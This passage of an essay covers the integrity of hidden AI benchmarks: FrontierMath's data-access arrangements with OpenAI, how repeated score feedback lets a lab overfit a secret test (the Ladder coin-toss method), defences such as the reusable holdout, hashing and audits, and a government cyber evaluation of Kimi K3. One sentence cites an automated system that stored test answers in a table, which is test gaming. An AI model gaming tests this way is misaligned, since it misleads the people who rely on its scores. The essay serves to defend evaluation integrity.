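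Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions.

Besiroglu had described the holdout as a set that OpenAI hadn't seen and that allowed independent checks. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it, so there was no finished holdout to check the record against when OpenAI announced it. Glazer believed o3's score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting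 record with o3* also reports.

Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship publicly and to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. It also protected its hardest problems (Tier 4) more strictly. By early 2026, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. In the easier Tiers 1–3, OpenAI still had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237.

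Epoch could now compare how OpenAI's models did on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on the ones Epoch held out. The figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

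Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results and found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. If OpenAI had trained on the Tier 4 solutions, its models should have done much better on those problems, but they did worse.

But the Tier 4 result also suggests that the held-out problems were easier. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 held-out problems. If the two groups were equally hard, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. If the held-out problems were easier, that could hide a modest advantage from having access to the other 28.

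Other companies' models could correct for a difference in difficulty between the held-out problems and the ones OpenAI had, since their makers had access to neither group. Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival each solve half of the held-out problems, but the OpenAI model solves 40% of the others and the rival solves 20%. Both models faced the same problems, so a difference in difficulty wouldn't explain why OpenAI's model leads only on the problems OpenAI had.

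### How repeated scores wear out a hidden test

Several people in the forum discussion worried less about OpenAI training on the problems than about it running them repeatedly to decide which methods to keep. A lab can do this without seeing the questions, because it can learn something about a hidden test from the scores alone.

Suppose a hidden test has *n* questions and its holder returns *k* scores. If the lab chose all *k* models before seeing any scores, luck can push the most misleading score away from the model's true ability by something of the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can be of the order of √(*k* / *n*). With 500 questions and 100 scores:

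- models chosen in advance: √(log 100 / 500) ≈ 0.096, or about 10 points
- choices that depend on earlier scores: √(100 / 500) ≈ 0.447, or about 45 points

These figures are only orders of magnitude because the formulas leave out constant factors, but they show how the error grows. Returning 400 scores instead of 100 adds little more than a point to the first figure and doubles the second.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a simple way to exploit the scores in a 2015 paper, *The Ladder*. An entrant who knows none of the answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions could fill in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin, submit them all and get scores close to 50%. The entrant then reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, so that 48% becomes 52%. The sheets now average about 51.8%. For the final entry, the entrant gives each question the answer that most of the sheets give.

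| Random sheets submitted | Expected score of the best single sheet | Expected score of the majority answers | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.6% | about 64% | 50% |
| 400 | 56.6% | about 76% | 50% |

Picking the highest-scoring answer sheet is the same best-of-N selection that labs can do with model versions. Combining the sheets is far more effective because it uses the information in every score. With either method, the entrant never sees a question and learns nothing about the subject.

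Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, returns less information. The holder announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is three points and the starting score is 50%. Sheets that score 49% and 51% get the same reply, so the entrant can't tell which to reverse. Once a lucky sheet has reached 53%, the next has to reach 56% to change the reply, and fewer than one random sheet in 200 scores that high.

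With a suitable margin, the error in the best announced score provably stays within the order of the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. For 500 questions, this is about 0.28 after 100 scores and 0.31 after 10,000. The guarantee is loose on such a small test, but it barely weakens as scores accumulate. The drawback is that engineers can't see real improvements smaller than the margin.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different scheme the same year, in *The reusable holdout*. The researcher has an open practice set, and a program holds a hidden set of the same kind. When the researcher tests a model, the program compares the model's scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and counts one use against a fixed limit.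 When the limit is reached, the hidden set needs replacing.

In one of their simulations, the labels were random, so no method could truly do better than 50%. A researcher who used an ordinary holdout to choose variables got a model that scored more than 60% on that same holdout. With the gatekeeper, the reported score stayed near 50%.

This would suit a lab that keeps two similar task sets in-house and trains on neither. It would work badly for a benchmark whose practice set is on the web. A model that had memorised the public questions would score much higher on them than on the hidden ones, so every query would use up some of the budget.

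### Why real competitions have worn less

The first ARC-AGI test looks like a clear example of a hidden test becoming less reliable with reuse. Its organisers used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions from 2020 to 2024 and returned about 10,000 scores. With *k* = 10,000 scores and *n* = 100 puzzles, the error bound √(*k* / *n*) is 10. The largest possible error is 1, so the bound doesn't limit how misleading the scores could be. The organisers warned that entrants might have tuned their programs to those puzzles, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) cites this as a new way for a benchmark to fail.

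But the organisers' own figures don't show much damage. In mid-2024 they added another 100 hidden puzzles, the semi-private set. The ARChitects, the 2024 winners, scored 53.5% on the old puzzles and 56.0% on the new ones. If four years of feedback had inflated the old score by 20 points, the team should have done much worse on the new set, unless that set was far easier. Each score has a standard error of about five points, so a small effect is still possible.

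In a larger study from 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 public contests on Kaggle, a site that shows entrants their scores on one part of the hidden data and decides the winner on another. They also found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first part.

One reason is that most entrants are trying to build a better model rather than work out the test answers. They submit sensible variations on methods that already work, which is far from the worst case in the formula. Another reason is that image classifiers make much more similar mistakes than their accuracy alone would imply, as Horia Mania and colleagues found that year. A hundred classifiers therefore have far fewer independent chances of a lucky score than a hundred sets of random answers. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, and many of its test sets are large.

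Frontier labs have less of this protection. Agentic benchmarks often have about 100 tasks, and a lab that runs its own test can see which tasks each version passed. Automated search makes the problem worse, because a program that tries thousands of changes overnight and keeps whatever raises the score will exploit a weak test even if nobody intends it to. The compiler that stored its test answers in a table is an example.

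ARC Prize (2025) announced a new procedure for the second version of its test. The live leaderboard would use the semi-private puzzles, and entries would be scored on the fully private ones only once, after submissions closed. Entrants could still overfit to the leaderboard puzzles, but they couldn't use the final test as feedback. A lab could easily do the same by keeping one hidden set for milestones during development and another that its testers use only on the release candidate.

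### Ways to check a test without publishing it

A secret test can still be bad. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Outsiders had been able to read only 12 problems in all.

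An outside auditor allowed to read 30 randomly chosen problems could have shown much earlier that the estimate was wrong. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the auditor recognised every fault, the chance of finding three or fewer would be about one in 7,000. In practice an auditor would miss some faults, since expert mathematicians had already vetted the problems. Checking 30 problems would also take a specialist weeks, but that is little work compared with writing the benchmark, and it doesn't require publishing any questions.

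Auditors can check contracts as well as questions. An auditor who had read Epoch's agreement with OpenAI in November 2024 would have known who could see the answers, though a confidentiality clause might have prevented them from saying so. An independent panel of three academics reviews ARC Prize's testing policy, data security and scoring methods, but not every individual result. ARC Prize also names its donors, which include AI labs, and says that sponsors get no privileged access to its hidden puzzles. Readers can verify the donors' names but not the claim about access.

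Publishing hashes takes even less effort. A hash is a short code, like the one that could commit a lab to its list of tests, and the test's holder publishes one for each question in advance. Adding a random string to each question before hashing it stops anyone from finding a short question by guessing.

If Epoch had published hashes of a finished FrontierMath holdout before the o3 announcement, nobody would have had to wonder whether the holdout existed yet. But the hashes wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI had the other problems, or that many of those problems contained errors.

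Published hashes work best when the holder also releases retired questions. Without earlier hashes, a holder could quietly repair or replace the worst questions before releasing them. If each question has its own hash, the public can confirm that a retired question is the same one used for the original score, while the rest stay secret. Epoch's corrections would then appear as a dated list of changed hashes, and readers could see which scores came from the faulty version.

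Retiring questions also helps detect leaks and wear from repeated use. The holder can run a new model on both the questions it is about to retire and their unused replacements. If the model scores much higher on the old questions, after adjusting for any difference in difficulty, that suggests information about them has leaked.

### Testing by government institutes

Like NIST in its face recognition tests, a government institute that tests language models has no product to sell. It may also get access that other outsiders don't. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, jointly tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. For comparison, they ran closed American models with the safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores.

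*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on a public benchmark, ExploitBench, and on a simulated attack that experts built for such tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. The simulated attack targets a company network, has 32 steps, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control | Average step reached in the network attack |
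|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |

Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model, on both tests, by 32% to 24% overall on ExploitBench and by 17 steps to 11 on the other. A company that had relied on the public benchmark would therefore have reached the same conclusion about which model was ahead.

This is mildly reassuring about public rankings, but the gaps were so wide that moderate gaming probably wouldn't have changed the order. Hidden tests are most useful for models that score close together on public ones, and the contest for first place here wasn't close. The institutes also ran only a few tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days, after which an institute could run any secret test on its own machines.

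Government testers have interests too. An American institute comparing American and Chinese models is less neutral than one comparing face recognition software from a dozen vendors, although a joint test with Britain helps a little. Outsiders can rerun ExploitBench and challenge the result, but for the network attack test they have only a description and the scores. An institute that wants people to trust its secret tests therefore also needs an auditor who can read them.
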